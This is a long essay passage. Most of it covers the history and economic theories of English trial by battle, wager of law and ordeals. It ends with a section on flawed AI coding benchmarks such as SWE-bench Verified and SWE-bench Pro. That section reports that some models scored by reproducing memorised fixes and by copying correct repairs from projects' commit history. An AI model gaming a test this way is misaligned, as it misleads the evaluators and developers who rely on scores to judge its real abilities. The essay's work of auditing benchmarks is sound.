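Appeals of murder, and with them the right to battle, lasted longer because they still gave the victim's family an option that an indictment did not. The family could bring an appeal within a year and a day of the death, even if a jury had already acquitted the suspect or the king had pardoned him.

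### The last fights and the last demands

Battle was becoming obsolete in land cases by the end of the thirteenth century, and fights were rare by the fourteenth. The last one is hard to date, but many accounts give 1446, when a servant who had accused his master of treason killed him in the ring after the master had drunk too much wine. The Spectator's review of George Neilson's history of judicial combat describes a later fight, at Winchester in 1456, between an approver named Whithorn and a man named Fisher. Outside England, two members of the O'Connor family fought before the Irish privy council at Dublin Castle in 1583, and a Scottish accuser killed his opponent in 1597.

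The best-recorded English demand for battle after that date came in 1571, in *Lowe v Paramour*. Simon Lowe and John Kyme sued Thomas Paramour by writ of right for a manor on the Isle of Harty, in Kent, and Paramour chose battle. His champion was George Thorne, a big, broad man, and the claimants' champion was Henry Nailer, a slender fencing master who served the Earl of Leicester. Elizabeth I did not want bloodshed, and the parties settled before the day of the fight. They agreed that Paramour would keep the land and pay the claimants whatever the judges thought fair, up to £500.

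Workmen nevertheless fenced off a plot 21 yards square in Tothill Fields, Westminster, and built a stage for the judges of the Common Pleas, the main court for civil cases. Paramour wanted a formal judgment to protect his title, so the parties used the procedure for battle to formalize their settlement. The court sat beside the empty ring, and the claimants deliberately failed to appear.

In 1631, Charles I prevented a fight between Lord Reay and David Ramsay in the earl marshal's court, which had separate rules. A party to a land dispute, *Claxton v Lilburn*, demanded battle in 1638. The king intervened and the judges found reasons to delay. No record of the outcome survives, and no contemporary account mentions a fight, so there probably wasn't one.

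By then judges and monarchs disliked battle, but they dealt with it case by case. Members of Parliament tried and failed to abolish it in 1641 and 1770. In 1774, as part of its response to the Boston Tea Party, the government tried to end both battle and the appeal of murder, which let a victim's family prosecute, in the American colonies. Edmund Burke supported the change and called the practice "superstitious and barbarous to the last degree". John Dunning, a leading lawyer, successfully opposed it, calling the appeal of murder a "great pillar of the constitution". Dunning was defending the family's right to prosecute rather than the right to fight, but as long as Parliament dealt with both in one bill, defending the appeal also protected battle.

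A Dublin case in 1815 showed that defendants might still demand trial by battle. A man named Clancy, facing an appeal of murder, did so, and the chief judge asked in disbelief whether counsel expected him to preside over a mortal combat. Clancy then pleaded guilty, which left the question undecided, and the court had him transported for life.

### Ashford v Thornton

On the evening of 26 May 1817 Mary Ashford, a servant aged about twenty, went to a dance near Birmingham and left with Abraham Thornton, who was about 24. At around four the next morning she collected her working clothes from a friend's house, and about fifteen minutes later a passer-by saw her walking home alone. Later that morning a labourer noticed her belongings beside a flooded pit, and searchers found her drowned in it. Thornton admitted having sex with her but said she had consented. Factory workers matched his shoes to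 footprints near the pit, although it had rained heavily before they made the comparison.

At the trial in Warwick on 8 August, a milkman testified that Thornton was at a farm at half past four, at least two and a quarter miles from the pit. If the witnesses had the times right, Thornton would have had to cover that distance at nine miles an hour, even if he had set off the moment Mary was last seen alive. The jury acquitted him of murder in six minutes, and the prosecution offered no evidence on the other charge, rape.

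Many people still thought Thornton guilty. Supporters raised money for an appeal of murder, and a local solicitor persuaded Mary's brother William to bring it. Officers arrested Thornton again in October 1817 and took him to London, where the case came before the Court of King's Bench, the senior criminal court. On 11 November, William's solicitor wrote that he doubted whether "our poor little Knight" could fight "his brutish opponent".

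Six days later, in Westminster Hall, the court asked Thornton for his plea. "Not guilty; and I am ready to defend the same with my body," he said, and threw down a leather gauntlet. William did not pick it up. His counsel, Nathaniel Clarke, objected that battle was long obsolete and that a man accused of killing William's sister should not be allowed to kill William too. Lord Ellenborough, the chief justice, replied, "It is the law of England, Mr Clarke; we must not call it murder."

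Clarke also pointed to William's youth and weak body. William was probably twenty or twenty-one, since he died in January 1867 aged seventy, though some writers have called him a teenager. He was therefore too old, or almost too old, to decline battle as a minor, and ordinary weakness was not an exemption.

Thornton's counsel, William Reader, said he had advised the challenge because prejudice against his client was so strong that no fair jury could be found. Keating, in a commentary for the University of Birmingham, considers whether the law let a strong man use his body to escape justice, or whether Thornton was the vulnerable party because a jury had already cleared him and he faced a second trial for his life. Reader's explanation supports the second view. Thornton used the challenge to block a retrial, and it worked because William Ashford was unlikely to accept.

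William's lawyers' only remaining legal option was to argue that the evidence of guilt was strong enough to take away Thornton's right to fight. Both sides submitted written accounts of the facts, and the judges heard argument in February and April 1818. According to the law report of *Ashford v Thornton*, the accuser had to show evidence of guilt so strong that it left the judges with "no possible doubt". The defendant could answer with fresh evidence, such as an alibi or his earlier acquittal.

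All four judges ruled for Thornton on 16 April 1818. Ellenborough went through the times and distances and thought it "not only improbable, but impossible" that Thornton had committed the murder. Even so, the next procedure the court had to offer was trial by battle. Ellenborough said he disliked this, but that a court had to deliver "the law as it is". He did not accept that battle had lapsed through disuse. Under English law, a right that had gone unused for generations remained valid until Parliament abolished it.

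The judges did not settle whether the court should formally order the battle or release Thornton. They gave William a few days to decide what he wanted. On 20 April his counsel said that he would not oppose Thornton's discharge, provided nobody took action against William. The court then put Thornton on trial again as a formality, this time in the king's name, and he pleaded his earlier acquittal. Thornton left by a side door to avoid an angry crowd and emigrated to the United States that autumn.

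### Parliament abolishes battle

Shepherd asked the Commons for permission to bring in a bill on 9 February 1819. He said that Parliament had never calmly considered the subject before, although three earlier attempts had failed. The appeal troubled him more than the fighting. It put a man on trial twice for the same offence, and it let a vengeful or greedy relative pursue a defendant whom the king wished to pardon. He reasoned that abolishing the appeal would also end battle in criminal cases. A separate clause would end battle in writs of right.

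Hansard records that when the Commons returned to the bill on 19 March, Sir Francis Burdett, a radical member, was happy to abolish trial by battle, which he considered as dead as the ordeals of fire and water. But he wanted to keep the appeal of murder as a check on royal pardons. His main example was the Kennedy brothers, convicted murderers whom the king had pardoned about fifty years before. Burdett blamed the influence of their sister, a lord's mistress. He also regretted that William Ashford had given up, because he wanted to know whether the chief justice would have gone to Tothill Fields to watch two men hit each other with cudgels and sandbags all day.

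John Copley, a lawyer who supported the bill, turned both points against him. He argued that battle could hardly be obsolete when the King's Bench had upheld it eleven months earlier, and that the Kennedy case showed how little the appeal protected anyone. The victim's widow had brought an appeal after the pardon. The brothers' lawyer was Dunning, who would soon call the appeal a pillar of the constitution. He advised them to count out 500 guineas and throw the money into her lap, and she took it and dropped the case. Copley told the story half a century later, and another member had described a similar payment in a different case, so its details may not be reliable. But the appeal was a poor safeguard against corrupt pardons if the accused could pay the prosecutor to drop it.

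Copley added that the right to bring an appeal depended on chance family circumstances. If the victim left a widow who did not sue, or who remarried, nobody else could bring one. An accuser also needed only to swear that he believed the defendant guilty, without first persuading a grand jury that there was a case to answer.

Charles Tennyson had a narrower objection, that the bill would change the rules in the middle of a case by taking away battle from people already defending a writ of right. He saw no urgency, since no writ of right had led to battle for 250 years and none was likely to in the next thousand. His figure goes back roughly to *Lowe v Paramour*, which had not ended in a fight either. Shepherd knew of no pending case but insisted on keeping the clause that covered them. If William had accepted Thornton's challenge, he said, Parliament would have had to rush through a law to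 stop the fight.

The Commons rejected Burdett's motion by 66 votes to 4, and the bill became law on 22 June 1819. Later writers say the Lords hurried it through all three readings in one night, perhaps because someone had demanded battle in another case, but nobody has identified the parties to that case. The Commons, however, had been considering the bill since February.

The UK Parliament called appeals "oppressive" and battle "a Mode of Trial unfit to be used" in the preamble to *An Act to abolish Appeals of Murder, Treason, Felony or other Offences*. The first section ended every kind of criminal appeal, and the second barred battle in writs of right, including pending cases. The writ of right itself survived until the 1830s, when Parliament abolished most of the old land actions.

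### Wager of law and the dishonest debtor

Wager of law lasted even longer than battle. By the later Middle Ages, the royal courts used it mainly in actions for debt. If a creditor had no sealed bond, the debtor could win, whatever the creditor's evidence, by swearing that he owed nothing and bringing eleven oath-helpers to support him. In a village, where helpers knew the debtor and had to live with their neighbours afterwards, this may have been a fair test of his reputation, but at Westminster he could pay strangers to swear for him.

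Creditors avoided the action for debt by suing in assumpsit, in which the claimant complained that the defendant had broken a promise and a jury decided the case. By 1558 the King's Bench was letting creditors use assumpsit for ordinary debts, on the theory that a debtor who failed to pay had broken a promise to do so. The Common Pleas, which handled most actions for debt and stood to lose business, objected that the creditor had to prove a separate promise.

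*Slade's Case* settled the dispute in 1602 by allowing almost any creditor to choose assumpsit and get a jury. John Slade had claimed £16 from Humphrey Morley for a crop of wheat and rye. The jury found that Morley had agreed to buy the crop but had made no further promise to pay. After years of argument among the judges, the court held that the agreement to buy already contained a promise to pay. Edward Coke, who argued for Slade and wrote the best-known report of the case, observed that debtors' consciences had grown so lax that private advantage tempted them into perjury.

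Wager of law survived along with the old action for debt. In 1824, in *King v Williams*, a defendant prepared to bring eleven helpers to court, and the creditor abandoned the claim. Parliament abolished wager of law nine years later. In both this case and Thornton's, the defendant won by invoking a proof that most lawyers had forgotten, and Parliament abolished it soon afterwards.

### Dating the three endings

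The dates when battle and wager of law were discredited are less certain than the dates when they were abolished. *Glanvill* made a reasoned case against battle in about 1187 but did not collect examples of wrong verdicts, as Peter the Chanter did for the ordeal a few years later. Using Peter's date for battle as well would barely change the gap of more than six centuries between discredit and abolition. For wager of law, 1602 is the latest sensible date, because creditors had been avoiding the procedure for decades before Coke complained about perjury.

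The end of battle's practical use is even harder to date, because it faded gradually. Counting from *Glanvill*, English courts stopped relying on battle after roughly 160 years, if 1350 is a fair end point, but it remained lawful for 632. The ordeals of fire and water went out of use after about 24 years, and the council's order came after 27. Battle therefore lasted much longer than the ordeal on either measure, but for most of the time it was lawful, almost nobody fought.

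| Mode of proof | Discredit date | End of working use | Formal retirement | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and water | 1191 or 1192, with Peter the Chanter's collected cases | About 1215–16 | 26 January 1219 | The Church withdrew its priests, and the royal council told judges to manage without the test |
| Battle | About 1187, with *Glanvill* | About 1350, with a last known fight in 1456 | 22 June 1819 | Litigants moved to jury procedures, and Parliament acted after Thornton's challenge |
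| Wager of law | 1602 at the latest, with *Slade's Case* | During the seventeenth century for most debts, with a late attempt in 1824 | 1833 | Creditors moved to assumpsit, and Parliament later removed what was left |

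## Did the ordeals work, and is that why they lasted?

A test can be useful without being valid. An ordeal is valid if guilty people fail it more often than innocent people do. It is useful if it leaves people better off, perhaps by ending a feud or frightening a thief into confessing. Two neighbours who toss a coin for a disputed cow learn nothing about who owns it, but they may stop fighting over it.

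Most modern defenders of the ordeals of fire and water argue only that the ordeals were useful. Leeson also argues that they accurately separated the guilty from the innocent. Either usefulness or accuracy might explain why courts kept using them for centuries.

### How a rigged test could find the truth

In Leeson's main example, a farmer accuses his neighbour Frithogar of stealing an animal. Nobody saw the theft, so the court orders Frithogar to put his arm into boiling water. Frithogar believes that God will protect him if he is innocent and let him burn if he is guilty. If he took the animal, he expects a scalded arm and a heavy fine, so he would rather confess or pay the farmer to settle. If he didn't take it, he expects to come out unhurt, so he has no reason to do either. The priest can therefore treat Frithogar's willingness to go ahead as a sign of innocence, and make sure the water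 is not hot enough to hurt him.

The court learns from Frithogar's choice, not from the water. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which two kinds of people reveal which kind they are by choosing differently.

Parts of the ritual fit this account. In one formula, the priest commanded the accused in God's name not to enter the church if he was guilty and had not confessed. The historian Keith Thomas also thought guilty people often lost their nerve before the test, as Ho notes in *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* (2003).

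The hot iron ritual also gave the priest chances to cheat. He could keep the fire low while he was alone with the accused, draw out the last prayer while the iron cooled, or use extra holy water. He could also be lenient when he judged the wound, since almost any burn would have festered a little without disinfectant. But the rules required two men from each side to check that the iron was hot enough. Leeson suggests that a priest could have shown them a different iron, though he gives no example of one who did.

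### What happens when people stop believing

Suppose courts send 100 people to the ordeal, 60 of them guilty, and priests clear everyone who goes through with it. Some of the accused fully believe in God's judgment, while the rest have worked out that everyone passes. Guilty believers confess or settle, and everyone else takes the ordeal.

| Share who believe | Guilty people who take the test | Everyone who takes the test | Guilty share of those tested |
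|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 90% | 6 | 46 | 13% |
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 43% |
| 20% | 48 | 88 | 55% |
| 0% | 60 | 100 | 60% |

With full belief, the priest makes no mistakes. With 50 per cent belief, he frees 30 guilty people. With no belief, he learns nothing from a person's willingness to take the test.

Disbelief can also cause the opposite error. If the disbelievers expect the iron to burn everyone, the innocent ones will confess or settle too. At 50 per cent belief, 20 innocent people would then be held responsible for crimes they did not commit.

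Leeson's answer is that priests could keep sceptics honest by failing some of the people they tested. In his fuller model, everyone thinks there is a probability *p* that God really decides the result. If God does not, the priest fails a share *q* of those tested. Let *x* be the cost of confessing or settling, as a fraction of the cost of failing. A guilty person sees his chance of failing as *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, while an innocent person sees it as only (1 − *p*)*q*. The guilty stay away and the innocent come forward if

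(1 − *p*)*q* < *x* < *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

Suppose that settling is 30 per cent as bad as failing the ordeal. If people put the chance of divine judgment above 30 per cent, the priest need not fail anyone. If they put it at 20 per cent, he must fail between 12.5 and 37.5 per cent of those tested. The lower figure means failing about five of the 40 innocent people.

If they put it at 1 per cent, the priest has to fail between 29.3 and 30.3 per cent. Leeson is right that some rate works for any belief above zero, but no parish priest could have kept the rate within a range of one percentage point. He would also have had to know how strongly people believed. Leeson thinks priests could judge this from churchgoing and confession, which seems optimistic.

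The model also requires that a guilty suspect could avoid the ordeal and suffer less than if he failed it, which English law often did not allow. A suspect named by one of Henry II's juries had no private accuser to pay off, and a court would convict him if he confessed. If the punishment for confessing was as severe as for failing, a guilty man with any hope of passing might as well go into the water. He could try to run away instead, but he would have to give up his home and livelihood.

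### What the pass rates can show

Leeson tests his theory against two sets of records. The larger, a register from the basilica at Várad in Hungary (now Oradea in Romania), lists 308 hot iron cases from 1208 to 1235. The parties settled 75 of them, and the accuser withdrew in another 25, sometimes after the accused had carried the iron but before anyone unwrapped his hand. In the remaining 208 cases, 130 people passed and 78 failed, a pass rate of 62.5 per cent.

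*Cold Water and Hot Iron* (Kerr, Forsyth and Plyley, 1992) reports 19 results from the English royal courts' plea rolls of 1194 to 1219. Fourteen of the 16 people who went into the water passed, as did all three who carried the iron, for an overall pass rate of 89 per cent. Leeson leaves out a similar number of results from rolls that noted only failures, which were the only results that affected the exchequer's income. Including them would have pulled the pass rate below half only because those rolls omitted passes.

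The Hungarian results are good evidence of leniency. Red-hot iron should injure nearly everyone who carries it, so the 130 passes suggest that priests cooled the iron, judged the wounds leniently, or both.

The English results are much weaker evidence. Kerr and colleagues estimate that a lean man has about an 80 per cent chance of sinking, so about 13 of 16 such men would pass without anyone's help. The remaining three people carried the iron, and even at the Hungarian pass rate, all three would pass about a quarter of the time.

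English judges seem to have chosen between the tests with some care. Kerr and colleagues counted 91 ordeals in the rolls of the travelling royal courts between 1194 and 1208. Of the 84 men, 79 went to the water, one to the iron and four to a test the rolls don't specify. All seven women went to the iron. When a man and a woman faced the same burglary charge, the judges sent him to the water and her to the iron, and they did the same in a murder case.

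A lean woman has only about a 40 per cent chance of sinking, which counted as passing the water ordeal. Leeson infers that judges usually gave women a different ordeal so that both sexes had a good chance of passing. Modesty could also explain this choice, since the accused stripped for the water.

None of these figures shows whether the right people passed. At Várad, 78 of the 208 people tested failed, a pass rate of 62.5 per cent. That could have happened because those 78 were the only guilty people, because priests failed people at random, or because priests failed poor strangers and passed their own parishioners. Checking accuracy would require independent knowledge of guilt, and courts used ordeals because they didn't have any.

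The 78 failures are a problem for Leeson's argument. If his sorting worked perfectly, everyone who took the test was innocent, and the court wrongly condemned 78 people, more than a third of those tested. If many of the 78 were guilty, the threat of God's judgment had not kept them away, and the priest could have given accurate results only by judging them in some other way. Leeson allows for this, pointing out that the accused spent several days with the priest before the test, but then the accuracy came from the priest's opinion of the accused.

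According to Leeson, Kerr and colleagues instead see the ordeal as a way of showing mercy to criminals. English procedure gives this some support. If Groot is right, jurors already thought that everyone sent to the ordeal was guilty. If the jurors were right about 14 of the 19 people in the plea rolls, then at least 12 guilty people passed, since only two of the 19 failed. That would be a terrible record for a test of guilt, but it might have suited a court that would rather exile a man after he passed than mutilate him for failing.

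Priests and onlookers could also rig a test against someone. *The Legitimacy of Medieval Proof* cites the Jewish chronicler Ephraim ben Jacob, who described a case from 1171 in which Christians arranged a water test so that it upheld a witness's false accusation against a Jew.

### Guilty people who volunteered

The medievalist Jonathan Jarrett attacked the theory in *Just one long ordeal?* (History News Network, 2010). His main example is a man called Sentemir. In 988, the monastery of Sant Cugat, near Barcelona, claimed that Sentemir's brother had left it property and that Sentemir had told his wife to burn the will. A priest testified that he had seen the will, but Sentemir denied everything and offered to put his hand into boiling water, trusting in spells he knew. His hand burned, and he confessed.

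If the record is true, Sentemir was guilty and volunteered anyway. He believed in the supernatural but thought he could evade it. One reader replied that the case was weak evidence because the Church stood to gain from Sentemir's failure. The abbot of Sant Cugat was one of the three men who presided over the court. That is a good reason to doubt that the test was fair, but it hardly supports Leeson's theory, in which priests use their control to protect volunteers. Jarrett conceded that the Church kept almost all the surviving records and so tends to win in them.

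Jarrett also objected, less convincingly, that the theory requires laymen who believe everything and priests who believe nothing. Leeson points out that a priest could adjust the fire and still think God was working through him, much as he thought God was when he absolved a sinner.

The historian Stephen White's work on lawsuits in western France between 1050 and 1110, which Jarrett summarises, raises a more serious difficulty. Litigants proposed an ordeal more often than they went through with one, and many of those who backed out had proposed it themselves. They used the offer to delay a case or press the other side to compromise. Litigants also had to consider who would judge their hands, so a man who withdrew might be guilty, or he might have expected an unfair verdict because the judges were his opponent's friends. The 75 settlements at Várad are ambiguous in the same way.

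Leeson finds further support in the treatment of Jews, who did not share the belief his mechanism depends on. Laws issued under Charlemagne in 809 and 814 let Christians clear themselves by hot iron but allowed Jews to use witnesses and an oath. This fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. The ordeal began with mass and communion, so it made no sense for a non-Christian, whether or not it helped the court learn who was guilty.

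### Battle as an auction for land

Leeson defends trial by battle on different grounds, arguing that it tended to give land to whoever valued it more. This mattered because land was hard to sell. In the early twelfth century, a holder often needed the consent of his lord and his heirs to sell it, so if a court gave a field to a bad farmer, a better farmer might never be able to buy it.

Litigants in effect bid for the land by spending money on champions. Suppose a field is worth £60 to Eustace and £40 to Osbert, and each man's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. Leeson's model gives these results:

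- Eustace spends £14.40 and Osbert £9.60, or £24 altogether.
- Eustace wins 60 per cent of the time.
- When Osbert wins, the field is worth £20 less than it would be in Eustace's hands, an average loss of £8.

In an ordinary auction, Eustace would always win, but he would have to bid about £40 to beat Osbert. Leeson counts that £40 as a social cost because whoever received it, such as a judge, would have a motive to stir up false claims. By his accounting, battle costs £32, and it is cheaper than an auction whenever the lower valuation is more than half the higher one.

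If Osbert is the rightful owner, he loses his land 60 per cent of the time. The test in the model might be useful, but it has no validity, because title does not affect who wins. Even its usefulness is doubtful, because an abbey could outspend a better farmer just by being richer. Leeson suggests that the farmer could borrow money or get help from his lord, but concedes that nobody knows whether lenders financed champions.

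The evidence better supports Leeson's claim about settlements. Russell found 598 English cases between 1200 and 1250 that mention battle. In 226 of them the parties formally agreed to fight, and in 123, about a fifth of the total, the fight took place. Some of the other cases probably have no recorded fight because a litigant died or failed to appear, or because the record is lost. But the threat of a fight evidently gave people a good reason to compromise. At least 82 of the 123 fights arose from criminal accusations, which Leeson's model of land disputes doesn't cover.

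### Agreement, lordship and missing evidence

Peter Brown (1975) and Paul Hyams (1981) saw the ordeal as a way for a small community to reach agreement. Neighbours had to go on living together after a trial. A burnt hand was open to interpretation, so they could reach a result most of them would accept, and nobody had to take personal responsibility for condemning a man. Jarrett takes a similar view of medieval justice in general, arguing that a court too weak to enforce its verdict needed an outcome both sides would respect, even if it was unfair.

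Hyams added that God was judging the whole man, not only whether he had committed one act. On that understanding, a jury's low opinion of the accused and a priest's reading of his wound were both relevant.

Robert Bartlett rejected this account in *Trial by Fire and Water* (1986). He found that lords and kings imposed ordeals on communities and valued the right to hold them. Ordeals became more common as royal power grew, especially under Charlemagne's dynasty, and they spread as the Church moved into new regions. Villagers may have influenced the result of an ordeal, but that doesn't mean they chose to hold it.

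Bartlett's objection applies to explanations of this kind in general. A practice's benefit explains why it lasted only if the benefit influenced people's decision to continue it. An ordeal might have left a village calmer, but a king who kept the ordeal because it displayed his authority would have kept it anyway. Leeson tries to supply the connection. He argues that whoever controlled a bishopric lost revenue when crime rose and so had a reason to appoint honest priests. He also argues that people kept their faith in the ordeal because innocent people who took it usually passed.

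Belief in the ordeal could survive even obvious mistakes. If a known criminal passed, people could conclude that he had confessed his sins or that God was giving him another chance. Bartlett describes a man in the mid-eleventh century who failed although he was innocent of stealing a horse. The explanation was that God had punished him for shaving like a cleric. Anyone willing to reason like this never had to admit that the ordeal was wrong. The belief was not universal, though, and Bartlett warned against assuming that everyone in the early Middle Ages thought alike.

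A simpler explanation is that courts had nothing better. The ordeal was a last resort outside England too, and a thirteenth-century German law limited it to cases where the truth could not be known in any other way. James Whitman, a legal historian, thinks that witnesses often did exist but kept quiet because they did not want to be responsible for a man's death. Either way, the judge had to do something about a suspected murderer, and an ordeal at least gave him an answer. The lack of a better method explains why courts wanted a test, but not why they chose hot iron over drawing lots. That choice depended on a belief that God spoke through fire and water.

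### What should have ended the tests

These explanations can all account for a test that lasts. They differ more about when it should end.

| Explanation | What should end the test | Fit with fire and water | Fit with battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of God sorted the accused | Loss of belief or of the priests who sustained it | Good | Does not apply |
| Battle gave land to the higher bidder | Easier sales of land | Does not apply | Fair for land, none for crime |
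| Small communities needed agreement | Stronger central government | Poor | Fair |
| Lords and the Church upheld the test | Withdrawal of their support | Good | Poor |
| Courts had no other proof | Arrival of a substitute | Poor | Good |

Henry II extended the use of the ordeal, and judges were still ordering dozens of ordeals around 1200. If growing royal power had made the ordeal unnecessary, its use should have declined under him.

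The sudden end of English ordeals after 1215 fits both Leeson's and Bartlett's explanations, because both imply that ordeals stop when priests withdraw. Secular officials evidently knew they needed the clergy, since Innocent III complained some years before the council that they were fining priests who refused to bless the iron. In Hungary, where priests defied the ban, the Várad register continues for twenty years after it. Nothing suggests that Hungarian ordeals were more accurate than English ones, so accuracy probably had little to do with why they lasted longer.

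Leeson's model also allows for a slower collapse. Belief in ordeals weakens when a mistake is exposed, such as when a supposed murder victim comes home alive. Priests then have to fail more innocent people to keep the guilty away, which produces more visible mistakes and weakens belief further. There is no sign of this in England, where 17 of 19 people passed in the last quarter-century of ordeals, although the sample is small and most took the water test, which was harder to rig. Bartlett's account of the timing is more persuasive. Some clergy had opposed ordeals since the ninth century, but it was only in the early thirteenth that reformers had enough power within the Church, and the Church had enough control over its priests, to make a ban effective.

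English courts gave up the ordeals of fire and water before they had a substitute, so the arrival of another proof cannot explain why those ordeals ended when they did. It explains the decline of trial by battle much better. Most landholders chose a jury once the grand assize offered them one, and fights over land became rare. Wager of law also declined once creditors could use assumpsit to get a jury.

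Leeson prefers to explain the decline of battle by changes in the land market. Between about 1175 and 1200, landholders largely stopped needing consent from lords and heirs to sell their land, and in 1290 a statute removed most of the remaining restrictions. By then battle over land had almost disappeared. The timing fits this explanation and the spread of juries equally well, and Henry II's reforms promoted both freer land sales and juries. The spread of juries also explains why battle declined in criminal cases, which did not involve land sales.

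None of these theories explains why battle stayed lawful until 1819, and Leeson mentions the abolition only in a footnote. Judicial combat lasted until the fourteenth century in Italy, Flanders and Germany, and until the fifteenth in France, Portugal and Hungary. England's last known fight, in 1456, fits this pattern, but England was unusual in leaving the right on the books for another 363 years. During that time battle was no longer giving anyone land, agreement or evidence, and keeping the right caused almost no trouble until Thornton invoked it.

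## How long do AI benchmarks stay in use after their flaws are shown?

An Act of Parliament ended trial by battle, but a developer can drop an AI benchmark by leaving it out of the next product launch, often without giving a reason. The end of a benchmark's use can therefore be harder to date. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can repair faults in real software. OpenAI publicly criticised three successive versions of it between August 2024 and July 2026.

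### The first version of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 public Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the text of a reported fault and the code from before the fix. A program then runs two sets of hidden tests on the model's repair. One set fails until the fault is fixed, and the other checks that the repair has not broken anything else. The model gets the point only if every test passes.

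The projects' programmers had written those tests only to check their own repairs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had complained that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required the repaired code to display an exactly worded warning that the setting was out of date. The programmers had agreed on that wording in a discussion the model could not see, so almost any other sensible repair would fail.

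OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether its models could act dangerously on their own. Tests that marked good work as wrong would make the models look safer than they were, so OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the problems. Three developers rated each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3 per cent of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject good fixes. OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent in all, though it acknowledged that its rule was probably too strict.

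OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 of the remaining problems and released them on 13 August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on the new set, compared with 16 per cent on the old one. An easier mix of problems could explain part of that rise, but scores also went up among problems of similar difficulty.

The original version was thus replaced quickly and in an orderly way. Xia and colleagues described similar flaws in a July 2024 paper, and about a month later OpenAI declared that the new set superseded the old one. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that because the new set's problems also came from public code, models trained on internet text were "likely to be contaminated on the tasks".

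### OpenAI stops using SWE-bench Verified

Developers soon began to report SWE-bench Verified scores as a standard part of their model launches. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test. It published its findings on 23 February 2026 and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

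OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the description never mentioned. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a repair that used any other name failed.
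- In 26, the tests checked for extra work. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.
- The other seven had assorted defects.

The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a strong model had struggled with, where we would expect to find more bad ones. The 82 bad problems the audit found make up 16.4 per cent of all 500, though the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 of them. Even 16.4 per cent is well above the 5 to 10 per cent error rate that a research organisation had previously estimated, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

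OpenAI also tested for contamination by using GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. In one case Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its output mentioned that a later release of Django, a tool for building websites, had added the setting that the hidden tests checked for.

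This established that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this had raised their scores. Later results give a rough idea. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems without having seen the answers, the highest possible score without seeing them would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. Yet a table of Anthropic's results in R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5 per cent in June 2026, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 per cent on 1 September.

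A score of 97 per cent means Claude Opus 5 passed 485 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of the 82 were probably just very difficult, and a model might occasionally guess the name of a missing function. But memory of the original repairs seems the most likely explanation for most of the 67.

### The short career of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, 731 of them public. When OpenAI checked for contamination, it had found fewer and milder problems in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

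The next day, a programmer who had audited 100 random problems from SWE-bench Pro warned developers not to switch to it, calling it much worse than SWE-bench Verified. The most common fault was that many tests were so lenient they barely checked the work, the opposite of the fault OpenAI had just described. One test expected the wrong answer because the benchmark's makers had copied it from a project before the project corrected the mistake.

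Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports the 80.3 per cent score for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June.

In the middle of that month, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had found the correct repair in the project's commit history, a log of every change to the code, and copied it. Epoch AI already guarded against this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all later history before running the benchmark.

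Artificial Analysis's index ranked coding agents differently after the company replaced SWE-bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests. With DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of 286 tasks, out of 731, that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. In the other, human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI settled on about 30 per cent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter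 had passed, so both could have missed some broken tasks.

Some of the broken tasks rejected good repairs and others accepted incomplete ones, so we can't work out the highest honest score as simply as for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because GPT-5.5 had scored only 58.6 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, far behind Anthropic's newest models. But the February audit and Artificial Analysis's decision were earlier, and neither came from OpenAI.

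### Who kept reporting the scores?

Anthropic reported scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in June 2026, more than three months after OpenAI urged other developers to stop using Verified. The same R&D World table lists a SWE-bench Pro score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but no Verified score, which fits OpenAI's policy at the time.

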